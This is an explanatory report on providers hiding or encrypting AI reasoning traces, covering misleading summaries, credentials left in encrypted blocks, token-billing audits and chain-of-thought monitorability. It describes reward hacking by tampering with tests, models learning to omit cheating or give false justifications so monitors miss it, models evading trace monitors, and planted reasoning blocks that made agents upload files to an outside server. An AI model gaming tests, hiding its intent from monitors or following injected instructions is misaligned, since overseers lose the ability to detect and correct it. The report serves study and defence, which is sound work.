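A customer who gets a summary or an empty field instead of the model's reasoning has to trust the provider about how the model reached its answer and how much text it wrote. The customer may also be storing encrypted text that contains private data, and has less information for working out why a product went wrong. Researchers have documented all of these losses but measured few of them well.

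### Summaries that misdescribe the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a problem about a pentagon from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The summary that Anthropic returned describes the model solving the problem methodically by applying the law of cosines, noticing two right triangles and setting up coordinates. But in the trace that the researchers recovered, the model called this a known AIME problem and gave the correct answer, 60, before it began to calculate. It also wrongly said the problem came from the 2019 competition.

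When a model has remembered an answer instead of working it out, and its reasoning is withheld, someone who only needs the answer loses nothing. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems would be misled, because a remembered answer is not evidence that it can.

The pentagon problem is a single example and doesn't show how often summaries mislead. To check more systematically, the researchers compared 18 traces from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on AIME 2025 problems, with their summaries. They kept only traces whose recovered length was within 5 percent of the length the provider reported. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, and 8 of the 9 corresponding summaries did the same. The ninth replaced the model's phrase "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates", which made a check look like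 a derivation.

This result is milder than the paper's main text suggests, where the team writes of a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries. The pentagon problem doesn't seem to be one of the 18, because its summary left out the early answer.

Other summaries went wrong in different ways. In one Opus trace, the model wrote down a half-remembered value for an area with a question mark after it, then dropped it. The summary stated that value as fact, then gave the correct area two sentences later. In the login example, the same error could turn "perhaps the expiry is unnecessary?" into a statement that the expiry was unnecessary. A summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning covered only the closing passage about how to format the answer and left out all the mathematics, in which the model had counted 1,920 favourable outcomes among 10,395.

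All 33 traces concern one competition, and the researchers had to rely on recovered text, so these findings do not give a rate for everyday work such as coding. Another way to judge a summary is by how much it helps a reader predict whether the model's answer is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that Algaba and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that how much summaries and traces helped varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the prompt.

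Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. The eight matching cases support this, since the summaries kept even the awkward detail that the model had started from the answer. But for models up to Opus 4.6, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed, which Anthropic considers particularly helpful for improving prompts. Summaries from the newer Mythos Preview lack this detailed opening, so developers have less to work with.

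Providers can also point out that raw traces are hard to read. Participants in the human study in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces the least interpretable and most mentally demanding of the kinds tested, and gave summarised and explained versions moderate ratings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an unrestricted trace can contain hallucinated content. These problems are good reasons to offer a summary, but they don't justify withholding the trace from a developer who wants to check the summary against it.

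### Private data that nobody can remove

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can reproduce or resume the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks in them. The decoded blocks contained 367 distinct personal details and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to an online account.

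Those two totals include material from benchmarks, which often give the model an invented person's name, address and payment card. The table lists real user sessions separately and shows how many of their items did not appear anywhere in the visible conversation.

| Type of item | All logs | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
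| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

File and repository paths account for 279 of the 704 items, and many people would not mind publishing those. The 126 credentials, which include 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords, are more serious.

These counts are approximate because language models did the labelling. One model flagged 27,165 blocks, and a second judged only 6,950 of them, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because the second model was instructed to count doubtful items as real.

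A person preparing a log for publication would normally search it for names and passwords and replace them. They can't do this in an encrypted reasoning block, because its contents are unreadable. If they edit the block blindly, the provider can detect the change and reject the block. The only safe option is to delete the whole block, which also removes the reasoning the model would need to resume the session.

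Asking an agent to remove secrets from a project can create another copy of them, because the model may list them in its reasoning to keep track of what to remove. The encrypted block then holds a full list that doesn't appear in the visible log. In one session with Claude Haiku 4.5, a user had pasted a key into the chat. The model quoted the key in its reasoning, noted the security problem, and decided not to repeat it in its reply.

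The 64 items found only in the reasoning may have a similar origin, if users deleted them from the visible text before publishing. The model may also have taken some from its memory of earlier conversations. The researchers consider these 64 less important than the wider problem that all 62 service keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly.

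Since the providers' fixes, strangers can no longer decode reasoning blocks by this method, so the risk is smaller than in July 2026. Customers still can't tell what the blocks they store contain, which is awkward for a company that has to account for the personal data it keeps. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone whose agent handled private information to remove all reasoning blocks before publishing.

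Before the providers introduced fixes, encrypted reasoning blocks could also carry hidden instructions into a conversation. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini reason about an instruction to back up every PowerPoint file to an outside server, then moved the resulting block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for a script to add a thank-you slide, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to that server. In another test, Opus 4.7 resumed a long research session containing a planted block and uploaded a file after every change. A person who resumes a stranger's session cannot inspect the block for such instructions, and neither can security software that reads only the visible conversation.

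### Bills that customers cannot check

Customers pay for the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". A summary of the reasoning does not help customers check the charge, because it is shorter than the text they are billed for.

When reasoning is hidden, a dishonest provider could report tokens that the model never generated, or make it write needless ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation. It argues that an audit has to work without the full trace, and should check both whether the reported count is reasonable and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer. Researchers have since proposed several such audits, and other researchers have broken three of them.

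*CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted outside auditor. In the version that *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested, the provider splits the trace into blocks of 256 tokens, computes a short fingerprint called a hash for each block, and combines the hashes in a tree until one remains. Handing over that last hash commits the provider to the whole trace, because changing any block would change it. The auditor then samples some blocks and uses a similarity score to check that they are relevant to the answer. *CoIn* reports that this catches inflated token counts in up to 94.7 percent of cases.

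The commitment proves that the provider has not changed the trace since handing over the hash, but not that the model generated the trace. Hoque and colleagues padded honest traces by repeating blocks from them, and the repeated blocks scored as well as the originals because they were identical. Repeating the entire trace raised the token count by 1,469 percent on average without detection, which would increase a $100 bill for reasoning to about $1,569.

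That figure overstates how weak a sensible audit would be, since an auditor could easily reject repeated hashes. But a provider can evade this check by adding a few tokens to each copy, which changes the hash while barely affecting the meaning. The most effective version of this attack still inflated the count by 984.8 percent.

The method in *Predictive Auditing*, called PALACE, doesn't need the reasoning trace. A model estimates how much reasoning a question and answer should have required, and the auditor flags bills that differ too much from the estimate. But the provider writes the answer, so it can influence the estimate. Rewriting answers in a longer style raised the estimate by 30.3 percent on average, and adding the word "boxed" at the end raised it by 82.4 tokens. The provider also supplies the estimator's training data and can tamper with it.

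| Audit | What the auditor checks | How the provider cheats | Inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Sampled blocks of reasoning are relevant to the answer | Repeats the trace | 1,469% |
| PALACE | The count is close to an estimate based on the question and answer | Tampers with the estimator's training data | 247% |
| Statistical test | Counts are consistent over many requests, with the reasoning visible | Over-reports some requests and under-reports others | 50.85% |

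The last row weakens the billing argument for disclosure. In that test, the provider could overcharge by half even when the customer could read all the reasoning, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "login" as one token or as "log" and "in", and the customer sees the same word either way. Publishing traces would expose gross padding, but it would not by itself ensure accurate bills.

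Hoque and colleagues trace all three failures to what they call a trust paradox, in which the auditor must trust evidence supplied by the company being audited. They conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence outside the provider's control, such as a rerun by a third party, a cryptographic proof that the computation took place, or an attestation from trusted hardware. Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected area of the chip and signs a statement of what it ran.

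Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, built a system of this kind, called TokenProv. It is designed for services where an agent's calls pass through a broker that chooses the model provider:

1. The user signs an authorisation that sets the permitted models, the number of calls and the maximum spend.
2. The broker and the provider both sign a record of each call that the provider accepts.
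3. The provider issues a receipt for the tokens used. Trusted hardware can vouch for the count, or the provider can commit to evidence from which it generates a cryptographic proof if an auditor asks.
4. The auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

The matching in the last step catches a fraud that checking receipts one at a time would miss. If a user's agent makes two calls, a broker could overcharge the user by submitting the genuine receipt for the more expensive call twice and leaving out the other.

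TokenProv shows that a provider can keep its reasoning secret and still offer a bill that customers can verify. With signed receipts, its online checks took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request in tests on five models and had little effect on server throughput. However, a signature shows only who reported a count, not that the count is correct. Proofs provide stronger assurance, and in a test with eight calls, leaving them until an audit cut the time added while serving customers from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

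The audit covers only calls for which somebody kept a signed record, and it depends on providers agreeing to take part. It also would not show whether the reasoning was worth paying for, because a count of 10,000 tokens can be accurate even if the model rambled.

These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any provider has done it. Panfilov and colleagues' work incidentally offers some reassurance, because most of the traces they recovered were not much shorter than the billed token counts, as they would have been if the bills were heavily padded. That comparison covered only programming problems, so it is not evidence about other bills.

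Anthropic gives customers some control over the cost. They can cap the tokens in a response, or set a lower effort level, which makes the model reason less. But they cannot turn reasoning off on several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so users of these models must pay for some reasoning they cannot read.

### Debugging without the reasoning

In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, the pseudonymous developer 0o_MrPatrick_o0 describes the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool saves on the user's computer. The entries for the model's reasoning contained a 600-character signature but no text. The developer could record the inputs, the outputs and the agent's actions, but not why the agent acted, and warned others to bear this in mind "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

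This is one person's account, but it matches the empty field that Anthropic returns by default.

One of the traces recovered by Panfilov and colleagues shows what a developer can miss. A user had asked GPT-5 to repair an operating system whose welcome message did not appear. The model checked the addresses used by the code that clears part of the memory and ruled that code out as the cause. Later, still without an explanation, it raised the possibility of blaming the same code anyway, while writing that "we still cannot identify code exactly causing" the fault. Much of the trace is barely coherent, with lines such as "Time to get intangible". A developer who saw it would know to test any proposed fix carefully, but one who saw only a fluent answer or a tidy summary would have no such warning.

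Software that checks a model's work also loses information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined how open-weight models handle questions that come with a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed that influence. For two of the models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90 percent. This suggests that a developer who receives an empty reasoning field from a hosted model could miss many cases in which something in the prompt misled the model. Summaries of the reasoning might preserve some of these acknowledgments, but the study did not test this.

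Even a full trace does not always contain the explanation. In 11.8 percent of cases in the same study, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Earlier tests by Anthropic had worse results. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The two studies tested different models, so they do not show that traces have become more complete, and a developer cannot assume that a trace with no sign of trouble leaves nothing out.

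People also struggle to find errors in long traces. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that traces were too long, repetitive and poorly organised, and lacked a summary. Self-corrections and sudden jumps made it hard to connect conclusions to their premises. Many participants relied on web searches or their own knowledge instead, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

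These complaints suggest that developers would benefit most from having a summary, the full trace, and software to search the trace. Willison's objection to o1 remains plausible, but none of these studies had developers fix the same fault with and without the reasoning, which would show how much time or accuracy they lose when a provider hides it.

### Changes that the customer may not notice

A provider can refuse part of a request, turn off the reasoning, or send the request to another model without the customer realising. Customers who can read the reasoning are more likely to notice, because the text would be missing or look unfamiliar.

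When Anthropic refuses a request for hidden reasoning, it openly labels the refusal, so an honest developer loses the explanation but at least knows why it is missing.

If a developer's software switches the reasoning setting on or off while the model is partway through a task that uses tools, Anthropic's service returns no error but "silently disables thinking for that request", according to the documentation. The service may also remove reasoning blocks that do not fit the structure of the conversation. Anthropic presents this as a way to preserve response quality, not as a measure against copying.

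Anthropic tells developers to check for reasoning blocks to confirm that the model reasoned. In the usual mode, however, the model may skip reasoning when a request is simple, so a developer investigating a poor answer could not tell from a missing block alone whether the model had treated the task as easy or the service had turned reasoning off.

The most serious claim about rerouting is still Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot secretly served Claude's replies to Kimi customers. Anthropic has first-hand knowledge of the traffic that reached its servers, but it is also Moonshot's accuser and could not directly observe what Moonshot's customers saw.

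Hoque and colleagues cite statistical tests designed to catch a provider that serves a cheaper model than it advertises. TokenProv takes a more direct approach. It ties each charge to a registered model, so a broker could not bill for one model and use another without leaving evidence. A much simpler measure would be to add a response field, like the one that already explains refusals, showing that the service had disabled reasoning. Developers would then know this without seeing any of the reasoning.

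## Does hiding reasoning from users keep it readable for the provider's monitors?

OpenAI argues that hiding traces from users helps safety by preserving evidence for monitors, the people and programs that check traces for misbehaviour. If traces were displayed, they would have to look acceptable, so the provider would train the model to make them look that way, and the model would then stop writing down what it intends to do.

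Researchers outside OpenAI also worry about losing that evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the ability to read traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Even if traces are fragile, though, hiding them from users may not be what keeps them readable.

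### Does a displayed trace need training?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a second model could summarise or clean up a reasoning trace before customers see it, so that the model that produced the trace would not need training to make it presentable.

Customers' complaints could still push a company into training its model's reasoning traces, though the company could make a binding commitment not to.

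### Penalising what a trace reveals

The best evidence for the chain comes from what happens when training does reach the trace. In its March 2025 study, OpenAI gave a coding agent partly finished software and told it to make all the tests pass. The agent could do this by writing working code or by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the agent and caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's trace as well as its actions, since the agent often wrote its plan there in words such as "Let's hack".

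The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever its trace set off the monitor. The agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without this penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the agent no longer wrote down its intention.

The monitor in the penalty experiment saw only the trace. A monitor that also saw the agent's edits could have noticed some of the altered tests, so the experiment does not show that the agent had become undetectable. Losing the trace as evidence matters most where actions are hard to judge on their own, as in OpenAI's example of a bug planted somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code.

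The penalty also directly targeted plans to cheat. A company cleaning up traces for customers would more likely penalise insults, embarrassing remarks and dangerous details. Training against those might teach a model to omit other things from its trace too, but this experiment did not test that.

Google has found a similar effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google looked back at a small, non-product training run that had exposed the trace to the training process. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer. In a comparable run after Google had removed the exposure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

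That second run makes it more likely that the exposure caused the change. But at the end, the trace still contained acknowledgments of nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so a monitor would have lost much, but not most, of its evidence.

Training on traces can also make them more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's output. For a prompt x, trace c and output y, this is the average of

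log₂ [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]

which measures how much easier the output is to predict once the trace is known. If an output has a probability of 1/8 given the prompt alone and 1/2 given the trace as well, the trace supplies two bits of information about it. The method uses no monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to satisfy.

The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors after training that compressed the trace, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. But a monitor can predict an action from a trace that doesn't reveal the reason for it. If the agent in the login example writes "the expiry is redundant, so I will remove it", the edit is easy to predict whether or not the model recognised the security risk.

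### Training on answers alone

A provider that never scores the trace still changes it, because one set of weights produces both the trace and the answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update to the model is proportional to

(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here R is the reward, b is the typical reward it is compared with, and π is the probability the model gave to token yₜ. The sum runs over every token the model wrote, including those in the trace, even if R depends only on the answer. Training therefore makes traces more likely if they led to well-scored answers and less likely if they led to badly scored ones. Suppose an agent tends to produce an edit that graders mark down after writing "I could just remove the expiry". Training will make that sentence rarer, even though no grader read it.

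OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists this kind of indirect pressure as one way reinforcement learning could make reasoning traces less informative. It also lists limits on reasoning length, which reward a model for writing less.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, saw a trace change in this way. They told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. One training run included a KL penalty, a common addition that penalizes the model for assigning tokens different probabilities than it did at the start of training. That model learned to cheat while its trace described something else, whereas in the run without the penalty, the trace matched the cheating.

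A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to the trace as well as the answer. If the original model rarely wrote about cheating, an open admission is penalized more than an innocent-looking passage. The researchers describe their work as a small set of follow-up experiments, and comparing two runs gives only weak evidence for a general rule.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with a similar result. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. In their traces, the models often wrote a false justification instead of mentioning the hint.

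At least until late 2025, the effect was small at full scale. OpenAI tracked two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. The company warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

### Graders that saw the hidden traces

Hiding reasoning traces from customers isn't enough to keep the traces out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic each found that graders, the models that score responses during reinforcement learning, had been able to read traces that customers could not.

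OpenAI discovered the problem by building a system to detect it and scanning past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. (CoT stands for chain of thought and RL for reinforcement learning.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). At Anthropic, the problem affected 8 percent of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

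Outsiders could not have known about this mistake. In its earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing it. The post also noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable traces in its risk report, so protecting them had not been a priority for the company.

OpenAI concluded from two kinds of evidence that the accident probably did little damage. It found no clear difference between the rewards given by graders that could see the trace and those given by graders that could not. Scores on a set of monitorability tests also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training without the exposure for GPT-5.4 Instant and got similar scores, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

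Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. He was still concerned about possible effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect but large enough to matter over a long training run.

Two graders that both lack the trace might disagree 3 percent of the time just because their instructions differ, so the comparison could easily miss a 1 percent influence from the trace. The reviewer guessed that the whole run involved about ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of them and the trace swung its verdict 1 percent of the time, the pressure on the trace would equal full pressure on 1.5 billion tokens. He thinks this could exceed the pressure in almost any published study of how quickly training damages traces. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats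 it as commercially sensitive.

He also describes a kind of damage that the monitorability scores would not show. If the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to leave out such remarks and otherwise reason as before. Those cases would make up about 15 in every million trajectories of the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). OpenAI's staff told him they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

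The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3 percent chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind. Even if it did, he expects that a trace would usually still reveal a harmful act as the model carried it out. But OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad aims.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately trained models to change their reasoning traces, for example to sound more confident. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the training of any released model did, but the amounts of training OpenAI tried were not enough to change the properties it measured. This gives some reassurance about mild pressure on style. Customers' complaints might produce something closer to that than to a penalty for admitting to cheating. But training may change a habit of sounding confident much faster or slower than it changes a rare admission of bad intent.

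Redwood Research warns against treating accidental grading of reasoning traces as the main danger. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on uninformative traces. Training on answers may harm readability more than grading a small share of traces did. Hiding reasoning from customers does not prevent either problem.

### Monitorability from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations, which give a starting point for the trend, used 13 tests in 24 environments. In some tests, OpenAI planted a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had changed the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which of a few possible solutions the model had followed, or predict a property of the result, such as cheating.

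The score is the share of relevant cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating but flags 20 percent of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning traces made monitoring easier. The clearest exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning revealed that it was flattering the user, where scores were very low. OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. This approach takes more computing, which the company calls a "monitorability tax". Providers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer shorter, less informative reasoning, whether or not customers can read it.

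In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September it released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter outputs cannot explain the whole decline.

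OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what appears in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor may still be safer overall, but outsiders and staff have less evidence to confirm its good behaviour.

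OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, measures how well models can solve problems without writing a reasoning trace and how well they can control the trace when told to. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

Better base models (models before reinforcement learning) could do more without a reasoning trace. OpenAI judged base models by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also helped models reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its trace.

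OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their traces were not better at escaping monitors, which gives some reason for caution about that forecast.

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out a week later. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra "in some tests". The newsletter's author expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but accepts that monitors which see both traces and actions can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

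Even that combination can fail. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19 percent of its violations when it read only the actions. When it also received the full trace, it missed 51 percent, according to Exame. OpenAI's card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The institute warns that related models may share blind spots. The result conflicts with most of OpenAI's earlier tests and suggests that a plausible trace can sometimes cause a monitor to dismiss a violation it would otherwise have flagged.

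Test conditions may distort all these scores, because a model that recognises a test may reason differently in it. Exame reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of sessions from real coding work.

OpenAI hid the raw traces of its hosted models from customers throughout this period, and the models' monitorability still fell. Hiding the traces may have prevented a steeper decline, but the causes that OpenAI studied would operate whether or not customers could see them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose raw traces Google also hides, has even more control over its trace than current OpenAI models. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the test did not yet exist.

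### Showing a trace and keeping it out of training

OpenAI explains the value of an untrained trace by calling it "a private space where it can think whatever it wants and not be punished". The important part is that the model is not punished. OpenAI's monitors read the trace, so it is not private in the ordinary sense, and customers could also read it without punishing the model, as long as their reading did not affect its reward.

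In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor either the model's answer alone or the answer and its new reasoning trace. The answers alone helped the monitor less. Models learn to write answers that people will rate well, whereas OpenAI tries not to train the trace. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that training for an audience makes text less candid, but it does not show that an audience with no influence over training would have the same effect.

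OpenAI's December 2025 comparison included three models with readable traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model based on DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Publishing a trace evidently does not make it useless to monitors. But the models differ in size, maker and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publishing traces, and a developer may have polished its traces before releasing them.

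A provider that displays reasoning traces would need to take care to keep them from influencing training. If customers rate a response after reading the trace, their ratings reflect the trace as well as the answer. Training on those ratings would repeat the mistake OpenAI and Anthropic made internally, where graders could see the reasoning. The provider could avoid this by training only on ratings from customers who saw just the answer.

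A provider could use the same arrangement to test OpenAI's argument directly. It could train one copy of a model on ratings from customers who had seen the traces and another on ratings from customers who had not, then compare how often each copy's traces reveal cheating.

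## How hidden outputs can be logged and traced

A provider can hide a reasoning trace from a customer and still let an auditor read it later, as long as someone keeps the trace, or an encrypted copy, with enough context to show which request it belongs to. Showing that nobody has altered the record is harder, because the provider usually controls both the text and the keys.

### What a log has to contain

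Suppose the website owner in the login example discovers after a year that the agent stopped login tokens from expiring, and hires an auditor to find out why. The developer's log would contain only part of what the auditor needs.

| Entry | What the developer can save | What only the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Every message, instruction and tool description, exactly as sent | Anything it added or removed before the model read the request |
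| Model version | The model name in the response | The weights and settings that actually ran |
| Reasoning | The encrypted block, and a summary if requested | The readable trace, or the key to it |
| Tool calls | Calls that arrived, and their results | Calls that its filters stopped |
| Safety interventions | Refusals and other notices in the response | Interventions that it did not report |
| Time | When the software sent the request and received the answer | When the servers ran the model |
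| Proof that nothing changed | Hashes of its own files | The key that verifies the encrypted block |

Saving the request "exactly as sent" takes care because many agents rebuild their instructions before every request, for instance to insert the current date or describe a newly connected plugin. If a developer stores only the template and fills it in later, the logged request will differ from the one that was sent.

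The encrypted block is also easy to miss. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that when a Claude model streams its response, the encrypted field arrives as a separate event just before the reasoning block ends, so software that saves only the text fragments will lose it. Developers on Amazon's service who aren't using tools may leave out reasoning blocks from earlier turns or let the service strip them. The last request in a conversation may then lack most of the reasoning, so a developer who wants a full record has to save each block as it arrives.

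Log entries for safety interventions are the most likely to be incomplete. When Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, the customer received that part encrypted, in a block labelled as redacted. The log then showed that the safety systems had intervened, but not why. OpenAI now scans the contents of tool calls for leaked reasoning before it returns them, according to O'Shei. It can also hold back streamed text that might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware. If a filter stops a tool call, the developer needs a notice saying so, because otherwise it will appear from the log that the agent never attempted the call.

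Even a complete log of hidden outputs only helps auditors explain damage after it has happened. O'Shei objects that the trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a faulty process runs for longer before anyone notices.

### The encrypted reasoning block, step by step

The interface through which a developer's software calls a model often treats each request as new. The software resends the whole conversation every time, and any of the provider's servers can answer. But the model still needs its earlier reasoning, especially partway through a job with tools. The provider could store that reasoning and look it up, but this takes space and would break a promise of zero data retention. Matthew Green's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the customer keeps the reasoning in a form that only the provider can read:

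1. When the model finishes reasoning, the server picks a nonce, a number that it should never use twice with the same key.
2. Using a secret key and the nonce, the server turns the trace into unreadable ciphertext. It also computes an authentication tag, a short number that depends on the key, the ciphertext and an unencrypted header. The header may name the model, the format and the key.
3. The server sends the header, nonce, ciphertext and tag to the customer. It needs to keep only the key.
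4. The customer's software returns the block with the next request. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the two tags differ.
5. If they match, the server decrypts the trace and gives it to the model.

Cryptographers call this authenticated encryption with associated data. The providers had not published their designs, so Green inferred them from how the blocks behaved. The blocks grew when a model reasoned for longer, and changing any of the encrypted data caused an error. Anthropic's 12-byte nonces suggested GCM or ChaCha, two common encryption methods. His reconstruction of OpenAI's format is partly a guess.

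If the provider uses the method correctly, someone without the key can't read, change or forge a block. But an unaltered block remains valid when it is moved elsewhere. Green moved blocks into other conversations and even other accounts, and the servers accepted them. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When he put the resulting block into a new conversation on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked.

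Encryption also leaves the length of the reasoning visible. Green gave a model a secret that it must not reveal, then told it to do a short calculation if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the longer reasoning produced a longer encrypted block, more billed tokens and a slower reply. He tested this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit, and reports that he could use the method to extract secrets given to an application. Padding every block to a standard size would hide the block's length, but the bill and the response time would still reveal the bit. A developer who publishes a log should therefore treat token counts as information about the conversation.

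The bigger limitation for an auditor is that only someone with the secret key can check the authentication tag. Anthropic calls its encrypted field a signature, but Green found no digital signature in it. A provider makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An authentication tag uses the same key for both steps, so whoever can check a tag can also make one. An auditor would have to ask the provider whether a block is genuine, and a dishonest provider could make a new block and say it was a year old.

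### What one shared key puts at risk

Because blocks worked across accounts, Green concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers and rarely changed it. Sharing a long-lived key matters most to customers with zero data retention. Their provider stores no reasoning, but it can decrypt any block it later obtains, and so can anyone who steals the key. The provider also can't retire the key for one customer without cutting off all the others.

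A shared key also makes it harder to keep nonces unique, because all customers' blocks use the same set of possible nonces. A 12-byte nonce has 96 bits, so if a server picks nonces at random, the chance of at least one repeat among n blocks is roughly n²/2⁹⁷, as long as the result is small. That chance is about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks and about 6 percent for 100 trillion. A repeated nonce in GCM can expose the relationship between two traces and help an attacker forge blocks. Green thought that Anthropic's nonces were probably a bit too short. Panfilov and colleagues recommend using long random nonces and having the server check that each one is new.

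Green also warned developers who run chat services that a malicious user who can insert structured data into the conversation could add a reasoning block made elsewhere. The model would then treat that block as its own earlier thinking.

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues used portable blocks to recover hidden traces without breaking the encryption. The provider's server decrypted each block and passed the text to a weaker model, and the researchers got that model to copy it out. OpenAI said the same of the campaign it disrupted that month. The fixes therefore limit where a block may be used and how long it stays valid.

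### Storing the trace on the provider's servers

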